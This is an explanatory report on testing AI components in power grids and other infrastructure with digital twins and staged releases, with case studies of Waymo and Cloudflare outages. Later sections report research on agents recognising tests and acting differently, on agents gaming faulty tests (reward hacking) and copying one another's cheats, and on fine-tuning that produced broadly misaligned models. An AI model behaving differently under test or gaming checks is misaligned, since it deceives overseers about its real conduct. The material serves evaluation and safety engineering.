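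During the blackout, automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers raises the frequency, but it also leaves power lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage. EPRI warns that load shedding can make overvoltage worse. In the load-shedding example, a twin that modelled only frequency would show each disconnection as a success, even though in conditions like these it could push more generators over their voltage limits.

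### Drift and recalibration

Even a well-validated twin becomes less accurate as equipment ages and customers change their habits, which engineers call drift. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) focuses on changes in the relation between a model's inputs and outputs. A heatwave gives a demand model unfamiliar temperatures, but the relation between temperature and demand may stay the same. But if thousands of households install batteries, the same temperature leads to a different demand, and the old model is wrong even on a mild day.

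The simplest way to detect drift is to watch the twin's average error, but this can miss drift when errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model predicts 10 MW too much on cool days and 10 MW too little on hot ones. Its average error is zero, although it underestimates the effect of temperature. Chen and colleagues instead monitor the gradient of the prediction error, which shows how the error would change if each of the model's parameters moved slightly. These gradients average about zero in a well-fitted model, but in the example the average for the temperature parameter would move away from zero.

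When their method detects drift, it adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Retraining a whole neural network on a short run of new data can make it fit the noise or lose accuracy in conditions it used to model well. This risk is especially serious for a twin meant for emergencies, because nearly all new data come from ordinary days. If engineers recalibrate such a twin every night, it could gradually get better at modelling ordinary days and worse at modelling the loss of a power station.

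Before using the updated model, Chen and colleagues compare its errors with the old model's on the same measurements. They test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce by resampling the differences in blocks of consecutive readings, because neighbouring readings tend to share the same error. If errors persist for about a minute, 600 readings taken one second apart carry roughly as much information as ten independent ones. Treating all 600 as independent would make the margin of error nearly eight times too small.

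The researchers tried this on a mathematical system with sudden changes and on simulated metal 3D printing in which the material's properties changed gradually. The updated models predicted better in the periods evaluated after each adaptation. In the printing example, the controller that used them also followed its target more closely and broke its limits less often than the alternatives. Both processes were simulations, so the results support the method's logic but give little evidence of how it would handle a plant with faulty sensors. If a flow meter slowly drifts, a twin that recalibrates itself to the meter will build the error into its predictions.

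A check on recent data also cannot ensure that an updated twin still performs well in emergencies. The utility could keep a fixed set of recorded disturbances, run each updated twin through all of them, and reject any update that did noticeably worse. It would also need to repeat the AI component's acceptance tests, since a result from last month's twin may no longer apply.

### Differences between the tested and the live component

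The AI component itself can also change between testing and service, even if nobody edits its weights. A relay or small controller often stores numbers with fewer digits than the workstation used for testing. Suppose the load-shedding model runs on a device that stores frequency as one of 256 values spread evenly between 45 and 65 Hz. The steps are then about 0.08 Hz apart, so the device cannot represent a deviation of 0.05 Hz, and setting the cut-off more finely than one step has no effect. The same model would have passed in the twin, which uses ordinary precision.

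The inputs can differ as well. A simulated grid can give the component the exact frequency at every instant, while a real instrument has to average over part of the waveform, so it registers a sudden change slightly late. If the component was trained on exact values, a delay that seems trivial to an engineer may produce readings unlike any in its training data.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing, which let engineers study coding errors and delays in a voltage controller, is the most direct remedy for these differences. But the system connected to the hardware is still a model. If engineers connected the real relay to a twin in which solar farms never trip, they would measure very precisely how the relay behaves on a grid that differs from the live one.

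### Controllers that exploit the simulator

Training a controller by trial and error in a twin creates a further problem, because the training favours whatever scores well there, including behaviour that works only because the twin is wrong. For example, if a twin lets a battery switch between charging and discharging instantly and without penalty, a controller trained in it could come to depend on switching many times a second, which a real battery could not withstand.

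This happens even if the twin's errors are random and small. Suppose engineers score 100 versions of a controller that would all perform equally well on the real grid, and the twin's error varies from version to version with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring version will on average look 2.5 points better than it is. With 10,000 versions, the overestimate averages about 3.9 points. Trial-and-error training searches through far more possibilities, so it needs a more accurate twin than a test of one hand-written rule does.

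The usual defence is to randomise the simulator by training the controller in many versions of the twin, each with slightly different delays, line properties, loads and sensor noise. A trick that works in only one version then adds little to the controller's score. In the example with 100 controllers, averaging each score over 25 versions with independent errors would reduce the standard deviation to 0.2 points and the expected excess to 0.5. Robotics researchers have successfully used this approach to train walking robots and robot hands in simulation before running them on real hardware.

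Using many versions of a twin cannot correct an error that they all share. If none of the 25 twins contains the inverters' disconnection rules, their average will be wrong in the same way. Engineers have to know that a property matters before they can vary it, and in Texas the plants' own models had left out the missing property. A controller trained on very wide ranges may also be needlessly cautious on the real grid. Robot builders can work out how wide to make the ranges by dropping the robot a few hundred times, but a grid operator can't run equivalent trials on a live grid.

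Testing the final controller in a simulator built by a different team would catch some of the remaining problems, because two teams are less likely to make the same mistakes. Ma and colleagues found that a neural network's error jumped when they moved it between two models of the same grid, which shows how much such a test can reveal.

### Agents that recognise a test

A language-model agent, unlike a relay, may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers have found that recent language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some write in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial. In some experiments, models behaved more cautiously when they had noted this. Most of these experiments involved conversation, coding or office tasks, not industrial equipment, and a model that recognises a test will not necessarily act differently. But if it does, its results in the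 twin show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

Tests of emergencies are especially easy to recognise, because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's sessions are tests, that 90% of tests contain a major generator failure, and that only 0.1% of live sessions do. When the agent sees such a failure, the probability that it is in a test is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.90.

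An agent that sees a failure and has no other clue would be right to conclude that it is probably in a test. In a real emergency, when its actions matter most, the same reasoning would be wrong. An agent that is more careless in tests than in service could be as much of a problem for the engineers as one that is more careful in tests, because it might mistake a real emergency for an exercise and act carelessly.

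More test runs do not help with this, because any failure rate calculated from them assumes that the agent behaves the same way in service. Engineers can make that assumption safer by removing obvious signs of a test, such as equipment named "test", identical timestamps or readings without noise. Starting each scenario from a recent state of the live system, with its real alarms and half-finished maintenance work, is better than inventing a starting state. The twin still has to calculate what happens after the agent's first action, so live data make the start of a test more realistic than its later stages.

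Engineers can also measure the difference directly by running the agent in shadow on live data, finding situations that closely match ones in the twin, and comparing what it recommended in each. If the agent asks for human approval in 95% of the twin's cases and 70% of the matching live ones, the twin's results are unreliable, even if the cause is an ordinary difference in the inputs rather than the agent recognising a test. This method works for routine decisions, because a few weeks of shadow running would supply thousands of them, but collecting enough real emergencies would take years.

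The risk that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is less pressing for most AI in operational technology today. A small model that forecasts frequency cannot recognise a test, and language models mostly work in the business networks above the plant. The risk will grow if operators let language-model agents issue commands. A separate program that limits those commands would then be a better safeguard than good behaviour in the twin, because its limits apply whether or not the agent treats the emergency as real.

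## Can simulation reveal emergent behaviour?

Engineers can check every part of a twin against the real equipment and still not know how the parts will behave together. "Emergent" usually describes behaviour that arises from such interactions, like a traffic jam among self-driving cars. AI researchers also use it for an unexpected and wide-ranging change in a single model after a small alteration, as when a language model learns to write insecure code and then begins to praise dictators. Engineers need a simulation of many cars, the roads and the traffic lights to find the traffic jam, but they can find the change in the language model without a simulation, by asking it questions unrelated to code.

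### Bedau's account of weak emergence

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) considers a system of small interacting parts that change according to fixed rules. In Bedau's definition, a large-scale feature of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from those rules and the external conditions "but only by simulation". The external conditions include the starting state, anything that enters the system later and any chance events.

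Many systems can be predicted without simulating each step. A formula gives the speed of a falling stone after ten seconds without anyone working out its speed after nine. Bedau's example of a system without such a formula is the Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, grows irregularly and throws off moving fragments. Nobody knows a formula that predicts whether it will grow for ever, so people ran it and found that it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau argues that the need to simulate comes from the system and not from human limits, since even a being with unlimited knowledge would have to go through the steps.

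Bedau contrasts this with strong emergence, in which a whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts, and calls the idea "uncomfortably like magic". There is no evidence that power grids have such powers. If they did, even a perfect model of every component would not reproduce them.

If some grid failures are weakly emergent, simulation is indispensable, because reviewing the components separately cannot predict them. But a simulation derives only what follows from the rules and conditions engineers give it. If they leave out a link between two substations, the simulation correctly derives the behaviour of a grid without that link. Bedau also warns that such derivations are full of accidental detail. A single run shows what happens from one starting state, so engineers need many runs to find a general pattern.

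Some philosophers doubt that Bedau's definition picks out the right systems. Thorén and Gerlee worry in *Weak Emergence and Complexity* that large-scale regularities may provide the short-cut that the definition excludes, so that the concept might apply only to chaotic systems. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that a system can be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict it faster than by running it, without being unpredictable or emergent. Short-cuts would help engineers, because a formula for the whole system is quicker than a simulation and can cover every starting state at once.

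### Two stable controllers that oscillate together

In a hypothetical example, substations A and B each have an AI component that keeps the local voltage at its target. Like the controller in the earlier feedback example, each component corrects k times its own error at every step. When each is tested with k = 1.5 and the other switched off, every step multiplies the error by −0.5, so the voltage soon settles and both components pass.

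Because a power line connects the substations, a correction at one also moves the voltage at the other, by a fraction c of its size. With both components running, the errors a and b become

a′ = a − k(a + cb)

b′ = b − k(b + ca)

at the next step. If the two errors start out equal, each step multiplies them by 1 − k(1 + c).

| Strength of the link, c | Multiplier at each step | Size of the error after ten steps |
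|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.1% of the original |
| 0.2 | −0.80 | 11% |
| 0.3 | −0.95 | 60% |
| 0.5 | −1.25 | 931% |

If both voltages are too high, both components lower them. When c is 0.5, each substation gets its own correction plus half of its neighbour's, so its voltage ends up further below the target than it was above it. Both components then raise the voltages too far, and the swings grow by a quarter at each step until equipment reaches a limit or disconnects. An engineer testing either component alone would find no fault.

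In this example, a formula can predict whether the pair is stable without simulation. The pair is stable if k(1 + c) is less than 2, which for k = 1.5 means a link weaker than one third. The oscillation is therefore not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, although it is emergent in the ordinary engineering sense that tests of the separate parts do not reveal it. If the components were neural networks whose responses varied with the load and the time of day, there would probably be no such formula, and engineers would have to simulate.

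A twin that left out the link would always reproduce the top row of the table, so even 3,000 clean runs would provide no evidence about a grid with a link of 0.5.

A twin that includes the link can still fail to show the oscillation if it updates components one after another, as simulation software often does. Suppose component A acts and the twin recalculates both voltages before component B reads its error and acts. With the same k of 1.5 and c of 0.5, the errors shrink to below 3% of their original size after each component has acted five times. On the real grid, where both components act at the same moment, the errors grow. Engineers therefore have to reproduce the controllers' settings and the order and timing of their actions.

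### The case for large-scale simulation

The best argument for simulating a whole system is that engineers do not have to guess the interactions in advance. If they model the two components and the line correctly, the oscillation appears even if nobody predicted it. ByteDance's emulator can expose unforeseen faults for the same reason. An expert reviewing a planned change on paper will find only the interactions they can imagine.

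Simulation also allows experiments that nobody would permit on live equipment. Engineers can disconnect three power stations at once, or repeat a failure with one link removed to see if that link caused it. A simulated failure can be useful even if the twin is inaccurate because, unlike a clean run, it suggests a specific mechanism to look for. An engineer who sees the two voltages oscillate in the twin can then measure how strongly the real substations affect each other.

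One limit on this approach is the number of combinations of software versions to test. NATS typically has 5 to 15 groups of airspace sectors open at a time, according to Pepper and colleagues. If each of 15 groups had an AI agent running either the old or the new version of its software, there would be 32,768 combinations. If the twin could simulate all 15 groups at 50 times real speed, a half-hour exercise for every combination would take about two weeks with one traffic pattern and more than 37 years with 1,000.

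Engineers can greatly reduce the number of combinations to test by covering pairs of groups. Seven well-chosen combinations include every pairing of old and new versions for any two of the 15 groups. If conflicts arise only between two agents, running these seven with many traffic patterns would be a good test. But they could miss a failure that needs particular versions in three groups at once, and covering every set of three takes more runs.

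Another limit is that people and companies adapt. Suppose a utility releases a new forecasting model, and the owners of large batteries notice that it reacts slowly in the early evening. They may change when they charge, which changes the demand the model has to forecast. A twin that copies last year's charging patterns would miss this, because the owners were then responding to the old model. Engineers can let simulated battery owners adapt, but the results then depend on assumptions about what the owners want and how quickly they learn.

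A twin also usually covers only its owner's systems. In Bluebird's twin, neighbouring sectors cannot react, so an agent's mistakes can't disrupt them and later affect the agent's own sector. Grid operators in Spain did not own the generators whose protection settings drove the 2025 blackout. A twin is therefore most likely to omit links between organisations, where no single engineer knows both sides.

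### Decisions that are acceptable singly

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) reviews these problems in mobile phone networks. O-RAN, a newer design for these networks, lets programs from different suppliers control the same radio equipment. The programs may be designed for different aims, such as saving energy or reducing delay, and can work against one another.

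Belter and Głąbowski argue that a twin can predict an action's likely effects, but that this prediction is not enough to decide whether to allow the action under current conditions. In their example, an energy-saving controller decides to switch off a carrier, one of the radio channels that serve an area, because demand is low. A check confirms that the remaining capacity is sufficient. Before the action takes effect, a second controller forecasts a rise in demand and asks for more capacity. It would now be wrong to switch off the carrier, even though the decision was right when the first controller made it.

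One proposal is a separate program that records the assumptions behind each decision and checks them again just before execution. In the illustration, the program would reduce the carrier's power instead of switching the carrier off. In other cases, it could delay or reject an action, or reverse one already taken. The check would have to be fast because one class of O-RAN controllers works on timescales of 10 milliseconds to 1 second.

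The argument is logically convincing, and it identifies a weakness in gates that check one action at a time. But the scenario is hypothetical, and Belter and Głąbowski leave experiments to future work, so no one has yet measured how many conflicts such a program would catch. The program also needs a map of which controllers affect which equipment. In the voltage example, if the map included the line between the substations, the program could make the two components take turns, which would stop the oscillation. If engineers had left the line out of the twin, they would probably have left it out of the map too, and the program would approve both corrections.

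### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Cars sometimes also ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

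In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. No notable problem occurred in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the day, though not all of these were at dark signals. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

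SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is hard to reconcile with a count of 829 cars, and the authority may have counted stops as vehicles. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits the filing, since 4% of 1,593 is about 64.

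An invented calculation shows why tests of single cars would not have revealed the problem. Suppose that during a power cut, each moving car asks for help once an hour and the remote staff can handle 600 requests an hour. Apart from chance variation, 600 cars or fewer would cause hardly any queue. With 800 cars, the queue would grow until 200 were standing still, when the other 600 would make only as many requests as the staff could handle. Each request would then take about 20 minutes. A test with one car, or even 500, would show prompt replies and safe crossings. The real situation was probably worse, because waiting cars could block other traffic. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and suggests that such a jam is hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

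No new software release caused this failure. Waymo explains that it had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller power cuts, and that it was now adapting them to its current scale. The same setting can become unsafe as a fleet grows, so operators need to repeat their tests when the number of devices changes, even if the software stays the same.

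A simulation could have shown the backlog if it had included a city-wide power cut, the whole fleet and a limited number of remote staff. Smith calls such road conditions unusual but foreseeable. An outsider would have struggled to build that simulation, because Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars at a public hearing in March 2026. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University thought the event showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

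Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. These changes address an interaction the company now knows about. On 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). In each event, many cars had the same problem at once, but a test built around dark traffic lights would not have covered fireworks crowds or floods.

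### Cheating in networks of AI agents

Language-model agents that share no road or power line can still affect one another by reading each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way. Agents received programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code would always fail it. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

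When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated.

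Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any marks of acceptance. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of this gap may reflect differences between networks, since agents in a network where cheating is easy are more likely both to cheat and to have a cheating neighbour. The experiments in which Vaid changed only the record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

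A low rate of cheating in single-agent tests is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If each agent independently had a 1% chance of starting to cheat, a network of 256 would have a 92% chance of containing at least one that did, and others could then copy it.

The study also supports large-scale simulation, because its networks were a simulated workplace of real language models and revealed behaviour that was rare when the same model worked alone. But the results depended heavily on the details of the links between agents. Lone agents given one added sentence, saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents with an empty record and no such sentence. An honest agent's warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18, while in a separate experiment a note in the shared record made almost no difference.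 Engineers who simulate a team of agents with the wrong kind of message channel could therefore get the wrong answer.

The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, which used only OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. All the tasks were programming problems, so the percentages do not transfer to agents that manage a plant. The mechanism could still matter there if, for example, maintenance agents shared a log showing that one had skipped a required check and the system had accepted the work. Replacing the model behind those agents would be a reason to retest the whole group.

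### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, usually to improve it at one task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change a language model's behaviour far outside the task, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how their model, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The model seems to have learned from the apparent purpose of the examples as well as from the code.

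The 2026 study traced the effect to patterns of internal activity that were already present before fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked these patterns throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the patterns to a model that had never been fine-tuned, misalignment rose with the amount added, to as much as 45.4%. Together, these results are good evidence of a cause inside the model. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also made the effect stronger. Engineers might one day measure these internal patterns as a quick check after fine-tuning.

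For now, testers have to test the model's answers, and the choice of questions affects the result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions, so a short list of questions could miss it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight openly available models after fine-tuning on thirteen datasets, and found that models with nearly identical overall rates of misalignment could differ substantially in the kinds of misconduct they showed. An acceptance test that only limits the overall rate could therefore pass a new version that gives fewer rude answers than the old one but more dangerous ones.

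The effect is also less stable than the first reports suggested. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Controlling for response length also removed most of the apparent quick recovery that earlier work had reported when misaligned models were given a little further training on good examples. If a utility tried to repair a model with such training, better test scores might partly reflect a change in response length.

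These experiments concern language models, and a small model that forecasts grid frequency has no general behaviour for training to corrupt. The risk is more relevant to a control-room assistant. If a utility fine-tuned one on old maintenance logs in which staff had routinely skipped safety steps, the assistant might learn bad conduct as well as the format of a log. A twin of the grid would be unlikely to reveal this, because its scenarios cover only the assistant's normal work. The utility would need to ask both the old and the new version a separate set of questions about other matters, such as whether the assistant would hide a mistake or exceed its permissions.

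### What engineers can test

Engineers can test known interactions directly by listing the components that share equipment, data, staff or messages, then running them together in the twin with realistic timing. A test of the two substations would run both voltage controllers at once, and a test of a robotaxi fleet would include the remote staff.

They can also increase the stress on a system until it fails, to find its limit. Knowing the limit is more useful than knowing that the system passed a test, because it remains informative as conditions change. In the voltage example, the twin would show that the controllers become unstable when the link reaches one third. If measurements put the real link at 0.2, the utility knows its margin and can check whether a planned change to the network would use up that margin. In the invented fleet, queues begin to build above 600 cars, so the company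 would need more remote staff or fewer requests before expanding beyond that number.

Some systems also recover more slowly from disturbances before they become unstable. The voltage error takes 11 steps to fall below 10% of its original size with a link of 0.2, and 45 steps with a link of 0.3, although the controllers are still stable. Engineers could notice this slowdown by timing how the live system recovers from small disturbances, and then intervene. They can use the twin to find out how much slowing to expect before a failure. This warning works only if the link strengthens gradually. If an operator closes a switch and the link jumps from 0.2 to 0.5, recovery times will look normal until that moment.

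Unknown links are much harder to test for, because engineers cannot include them in a scenario. Comparing the twin with the live system can sometimes reveal one. If the twin's predictions for substation A are wrong whenever the controller at substation B acts, the twin is probably missing a connection between them. But this method finds only links that are active while engineers collect data, so a comparison using data from ordinary days could have missed the Texas solar farms' disconnection rules.

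## How is a tested change released in stages?

A staged release lets engineers learn what they could not learn from the twin, while limiting the harm a mistake can do. Each stage gives the AI component more influence over the live system, and someone decides at the end of each stage whether to continue. The table shows a possible plan for a new version of the load-shedding model. The durations and approvers are illustrative, and a utility would adjust them to the size of the change.

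| Stage | What engineers check | How long it lasts | Who approves the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Missing inputs, late answers, disagreements with the old version | Weeks to months | Protection engineers who did not build the model |
| Advice to an operator | Which recommendations operators reject, and why | About 300 recommendations or more | Control-room manager |
| Control within narrow limits | How often the model reaches its limits, how the grid responds | Weeks, including some real disturbances | Control-room manager and protection engineers |
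| One region | Differences from regions on the old version | Two weeks to a season | Head of grid operations |
| Whole system | Effects that grow with the number of sites | Several steps, each with its own wait | Head of grid operations |

Shadow running exposes the new version to real inputs, including readings from sensors that the twin's data feed left out. It works well for finding crashes and slow answers. But like replay, it can't show how the system would respond to the new version's actions, because the old version is still in control.

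When the component starts to advise an operator, the operator may reject a bad recommendation before it affects the grid's performance, so engineers have to count rejections as well as incidents. They also need to know that operators are judging the advice, since staff in New Zealand passed on a tool's wrong figures in 2021. To check this, engineers can mix known bad recommendations into a training simulator and count how many the operators catch.

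Stewart and colleagues suggest a standard of 99% correct recommendations. Showing with 95% confidence that a component meets this standard takes 299 correct recommendations in a row, or about 775 recommendations if three are wrong. An operator who considers three a day would need 100 days for the shorter run and more than eight months for the longer one.

In the next stage the component acts by itself, but a separate program limits what it can do. If the conventional scheme would disconnect 1,000 MW, the program might let the model change that amount by at most 50 MW. The limit should be measured from the conventional setting, not the model's last one, because a model that can raise its own setting by 5% every five minutes can raise it by 80% in an hour. Engineers should also record what the model would have done without the limit, because a model that constantly reaches it may have a serious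 fault that the limit is hiding.

### How large a canary should be, and how long it should run

The formula for clean test runs also applies to a canary. Suppose a new version has a fault that appears on average once per 1,000 site-hours. Running it at ten sites for one day gives 240 site-hours and about a 21% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 site-hours, or twelve and a half days at ten sites. Many operators would be tempted to approve the next step after a first day without faults, even though there was a 79% chance that this fault would not appear in that time.

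A hundred sites would reach 3,000 site-hours in 30 hours, but a fault that appears immediately would affect a hundred sites instead of ten. It makes sense to start with one site for an hour, which is enough to find a fault that occurs every time, and then widen the canary and wait for rarer faults. More sites are also a poor substitute for more days, because three hundred sites running for ten hours share the same weather and would miss a fault that occurs only on cold evenings.

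Engineers have trouble using a small canary to detect a change that makes an existing problem worse. If the old version fails once per 2,000 site-hours and the new one fails twice as often, the expected number of failures in 3,000 site-hours rises from 1.5 to 3. The old version would also produce three or more failures by chance about 19% of the time.

A trial of a component that matters only in emergencies should be measured by the number of emergencies it covers. If a region has four major disturbances a year, a canary that runs for a month has about a 28% chance of meeting one, and it would have to run for nine months to have a 95% chance. No utility will wait nine months for every edit, so much of the evidence has to come from tests with hardware and simulated emergencies, and a month in service without a disturbance should count for little.

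Each stage also has to last longer than a fault takes to appear. Suppose a release reaches 1% of sites immediately, 5% after five minutes, 25% after ten and all of them after fifteen. If a fault takes twenty minutes to cause visible errors, every site has the new version before the first alarm. A similar failure occurred on 29 October 2025 in Azure Front Door, which carries much of Microsoft's and its customers' web traffic. Microsoft says incompatible configuration data passed every health check in a staged release because the failure came later. The data spread worldwide and overwrote the stored last known good configuration. The disruption lasted nearly nine hours, according to InfoQ (2025).

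### Why a grid cannot be split like web traffic

A web company can send a random 1% of requests to a new version and the rest to the old one. The comparison is fair because the requests hardly affect one another and both versions get the same mixture of traffic. An engineer can't divide a power grid this way, because every generator and customer on a connected AC grid shares the same frequency. A canary substation running the new controller affects the rest of the grid and is affected by it.

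Operators can still use a system's natural divisions to stage a change. A new voltage controller on one feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to a group of customers, mainly affects those customers. A similar feeder with the old controller serves as a comparison, although the two may share a transformer. A company with several plants, or with several parallel treatment lines in one plant, can change one of them first. But the units may be less alike than they look, as Tencent's engineers found with the fourth plane of their network.

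When there is only one unit, engineers can split its running time between versions instead. They might run the new version on weekday mornings, when specialists are on site, and alternate it with the old one from day to day. But each version starts in the conditions the previous one left. If a new battery controller ends the morning with the battery nearly empty, the old controller will perform badly in the afternoon even if it is working correctly. Engineers have to discard the readings just after each switch or restore the same starting conditions.

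For quantities that the whole system shares, such as frequency, capping the new version's authority serves the same purpose as a small canary release. The new version acts everywhere but can change little. This also avoids running the old and new versions side by side, which can cause problems if they respond at different speeds.

None of these methods reveals a fault that appears only when most of the system has the change. Suppose a company updates the controllers of 200 batteries, each able to deliver 5 MW, and the new version makes them all respond at the same instant. Ten batteries can deliver 50 MW together, which the grid absorbs easily, but all 200 can deliver 1,000 MW, as much as a large power station. The queues in the hypothetical robotaxi fleet likewise appeared only above a certain fleet size.

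Engineers can use the twin to predict the effect of each step before they take it. If the twin predicts that ten batteries will move the frequency by 0.01 Hz and the measured change is 0.02 Hz, the company should stop. If the effect grows in proportion to the number of batteries, the full fleet would move the frequency by about 0.4 Hz instead of 0.2 Hz. Changes of 0.01 or 0.02 Hz are hard to see among ordinary fluctuations, so engineers would have to average measurements over many occasions.

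### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A feature file lists the traits the model uses, and Cloudflare's systems generate a new file every five minutes to keep up with new kinds of attack. At the time, each new file went to the whole network almost at once.

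Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in a database's permissions. The query that built the feature file listed a table's columns without specifying which database to use. Before the change, it returned only one set of columns, but afterwards it also returned the underlying copies, and these duplicates doubled the file's size.

The software that read the file reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 in use. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it, so visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so either the file more than doubled or it already held entries that the model did not use.

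Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. This would normally limit the harm, but here each resulting file went to the whole network, and the gradual release made the cause harder to find. The query ran on some part of the cluster every five minutes. If that part had the change, the network received a bad file; otherwise it received a good one and recovered. With a tenth of the cluster changed, there would be a 72% chance of at least one bad file within an hour.

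Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack because the network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal error. They became more suspicious when the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. If they had been able to plot errors against the version of the file in use, the alternation would have been an excellent clue that the file was the cause.

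| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:20–11:28 | Errors begin in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Engineers open an incident call |
| 13:05 | They route two dependent services around the failing software |
| 13:37 | Confident that the file is the trigger, they work on restoring an earlier version |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation and distribution of new files, and the old file passes a test |
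| 14:30 | The old file reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Engineers took about two hours to conclude that the file was the cause and less than an hour to replace it. They spent much of the remaining time restarting services and dealing with a backlog of customers trying to log in.

Loading the file on a single machine for a minute would have exposed this fault before release, because a file above the limit crashed the new version of the software every time. A twin would also have caught it if engineers had tested the database change together with the program that builds the file. A test of the database alone would have passed, because the database correctly returned everything that matched the query.

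### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to employees' traffic and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans (Cloudflare, 2026). Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached 90% of servers within seconds.

The team that owns a service defines the release steps, the waiting times and the signs of a successful release. *Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) gives the example of a service that should return server errors to fewer than 0.1% of requests over ten minutes. The system continues, pauses or reverses the release depending on such figures. Cloudflare also runs the checks on data from past incidents to see how quickly they would have reacted. A power utility could do the same with its recorded disturbances.

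After a second outage in December, Cloudflare set out to apply this procedure to configuration, and on 1 May 2026 it reported that the work was finished. A new tool, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, whether a data file or a single switch, and releases it gradually with health checks and automatic reversal. Software now rejects a file it cannot read and keeps the last known good configuration. If that is also missing, the bot detector lets traffic through without its usual protection, which Cloudflare considers better than an outage. Some services also run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and the most critical groups receive changes last and more slowly.

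Cloudflare says that the November file would now fail at an early stage, after affecting at most a small percentage of traffic. This prediction is convincing because the fault was immediate and produced obvious errors. The reforms would be less certain to catch a file that is wrong but that the software can still read. During the November outage, customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no error pages, but every request got a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also turned away real visitors. A check that counts only server errors would have missed this problem.

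Which customers receive a change first matters too. In the December outage, only customers on the older software who used a particular set of firewall rules had errors. A canary with no such customers would have run for weeks without a problem. Starting with free customers limits the commercial damage, but engineers also need to include some sites with each important combination of settings.

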